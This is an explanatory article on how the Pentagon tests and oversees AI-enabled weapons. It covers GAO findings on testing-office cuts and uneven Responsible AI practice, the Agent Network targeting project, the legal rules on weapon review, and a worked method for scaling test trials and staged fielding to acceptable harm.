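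The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one field with a gap, which matters because jamming greatly affects drones. A stopped support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

These staff also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using a fast-track purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. The route is for systems that a service hopes to prototype or field within five years. Oversight of these programs is less assured than oversight of the largest weapons programs, and GAO asked whether explicit requirements are needed to guarantee it. The route suits new drones and software, so this gap in oversight is likely to affect AI more than it affects ships.

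GAO's findings depend heavily on statements from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. In its summary, GAO also doesn't identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the lost staff would have caught, though it may be too early for one to appear. The claimed savings are also hard to judge. The canceled GPS control system cost more than $7 billion, about 23 years' worth of those savings, so preventing one such failure would pay for the office for a long time. But most of that program took place before the cuts, and the larger office didn't prevent the failure.

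Outsiders now have less information about weapons testing. The Pentagon ended its public weapons testing reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress whenever the testing director submits a restricted report. Ending publication also weakens one of the signals that the ethical argument recommends, because rivals have less reason to believe that the United States tests its weapons carefully if they can't see that it does.

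Authority over AI testing has also become more concentrated. According to GAO's October 2026 report, the Pentagon placed its AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. The same official oversees developmental testing and set up the board that can waive test rules. This may speed up decisions, but it makes one person responsible both for protecting tests and for removing them when they get in the way.

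### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

For its October report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The questions concerned the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets, 2021 guidelines that cover oversight, verification and monitoring but have less force than a formal instruction. The table combines results from NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

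| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Guidance sets up an oversight body, or has begun to | 9 |
| Guidance has begun to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| The system's outputs will be continuously monitored after deployment | 7 |
| The respondent didn't know whether they would be | 3 |
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| No project requirements matched the tenets | 4 |

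A careful team will find risks in almost any system, so the four offices that found none may be more worrying than the six that found some, unless those four had harmless projects. The three that didn't know about monitoring are a clearer concern, though some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

Ten projects are under 3 percent of the 378 the department had counted, and GAO warned that the results don't represent the rest. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before the January strategy, so it can't show the effects of the push for speed. It covered policies and plans but didn't measure how well anyone tested.

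Some obstacles were practical. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the GAO report, the Marine Corps couldn't use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems, and the Air Force had trouble seeing inside companies' proprietary models. The division that runs the program had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and its officials doubted they would fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed but had made neither change by October 22, NPR reported.

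### The promise made for Agent Network

Agent Network is one of seven priority projects in the January strategy. Its software agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, including targets, within seconds. When the project launched in June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It also stated that the agents don't select or strike targets by themselves.

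The announcement doesn't specify who will do the testing, what would count as a pass or whether anyone will publish the results. No test results appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the department has kept its promise. The strategy required first demonstrations of all seven projects within six months, by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. There is no public evidence that testers caused the delay, though it could be a good sign if they did.

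Even a sincere promise would be hard to keep, because the Pentagon's testing manual doesn't cover generative AI. Richard and colleagues cite the Agent Network announcement as a reason for their study of methods for testing agents. They separate the methods testers can use now from those nobody has validated for agents, and identify gaps where no candidate method exists.

A defense intelligence security official outside the program told reporters that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official was describing agents across the whole department, many of which do office work. A single network with a fixed set of users should be easier to watch.

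Testers would also have to measure how often commanders working at operational speed catch bad options, since an option that arrives within seconds could take an hour to verify.

### Which rules are binding?

International law requires many states to review new weapons, but it doesn't specify how much testing they must do. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States hasn't ratified it but reviews weapons under its own policy.

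| Rule | Legally binding? | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, for states that joined the protocol | Requires a legal review; doesn't mention testing |
| US law on operational testing | Yes, for the largest American weapon programs | Requires operational testing before full-rate production |
| Pentagon rules such as Directive 3000.09 | Within the department, which can change them | Require tests in some detail |
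| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | No | Calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life |
| Guiding principles from UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2019 | No | Call for risk assessment during design and testing |

Article 36 indirectly creates a need for tests. The law of war forbids attacks that can't distinguish fighters from civilians, and a lawyer can't judge whether the patrol boat distinguishes armed boats from ferries without seeing how often it confuses them. But the article doesn't set a testing method or an acceptable error rate, and states don't have to publish their reviews. It is also disputed whether a planning agent counts as a "means or method of warfare".

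More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led 2023 declaration, but China and Russia have not. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are binding, but the act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and the convention excludes national defense.

In the United States, the choice of purchasing route matters because a system on the fast track may avoid a legal requirement that the Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive for a major program.

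### Matching the tests to the possible harm

Because the law leaves the amount open, officials need some other way to set it. One is to decide how much harm is acceptable and work backward:

highest acceptable failure rate = accepted injuries per year ÷ (encounters per year × chance that a failure injures someone).

Suppose the navy accepts one injury a year to bystanders. A patrol boat that meets ten vessels a day has 3,650 encounters a year, and one failure in ten injures somebody. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

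1 ÷ (3,650 × 0.1) = 1 in 365,

which takes about 1,095 clean trials to demonstrate with 95 percent confidence. For a fleet of 100 boats, the limit falls to 1 in 36,500 and the number of trials rises to 109,500. At four a day, they would take 75 years.

Limits on how a system is used can reduce the testing it needs by making each failure less harmful. If a speed cap near other vessels meant that only one failure in a hundred injured someone, a single boat would need about 110 trials without a failure, or four weeks at sea. But an attacker could outrun a slow boat more easily, so the cap would weaken protection.

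The same reasoning supports light testing for an agent that drafts orders for spare parts, where most mistakes only waste money, and much heavier testing for one that proposes targets. The weak point in this reasoning is the estimate of harm, because officials in a hurry have a reason to call a system "decision support" and treat it as harmless on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. The January strategy describes Agent Network's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the harm a mistake could do varies enormously across that range.

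### Releasing a system in stages

The navy doesn't have to choose between 75 years of trials and 100 untested boats. It can put one boat into service after the first 1,095 trials, which take about nine months, and let its record justify the next few. On the same assumptions, every 1,095 encounters without a failure support one boat:

| Year of service | Boats in use | Total encounters without a failure | Boats the record then supports |
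|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,650 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 14,600 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 62,050 | 56 |
| 4 | 56 | 266,450 | 243 |

The full fleet of 100 could be in service in the fifth year. This schedule works only if the boats fail far less often than the limit allows, because a boat that failed once in 365 encounters would have about ten failures in its first year. The software must also stay the same, and later harbors must resemble the first. Even a record without failures would be evidence mainly about collisions, not attacks. A navy at war couldn't wait five years and would have to accept more risk at each stage.

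A military can also approve a system's functions in stages. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* cites a proposal to certify only some functions at first and to widen a system's freedom gradually, much as hospitals do with trainee doctors. The patrol boat might begin by only following suspicious vessels and alerting the operator. Later it could block their path, and only after that would the navy consider arming it. An agent could start by drafting plans that staff compare with their own. This lets forces use some functions early, while testers continue to work on those that could do the most damage.

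Staged release depends on monitoring after fielding, because each expansion is based on the record from the previous stage. Somebody has to log near misses as well as injuries and have the authority to halt the expansion or withdraw the boats. Officials also have to decide in advance which changes would make a test result invalid. The rapid feedback that Hegseth wants could supply much of this evidence, if operators reported the system's errors as well as how often they used it.

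The records also have to remain available. The operational testing office relies on a contractor-managed data repository, and GAO has asked whether the Pentagon needs its own.
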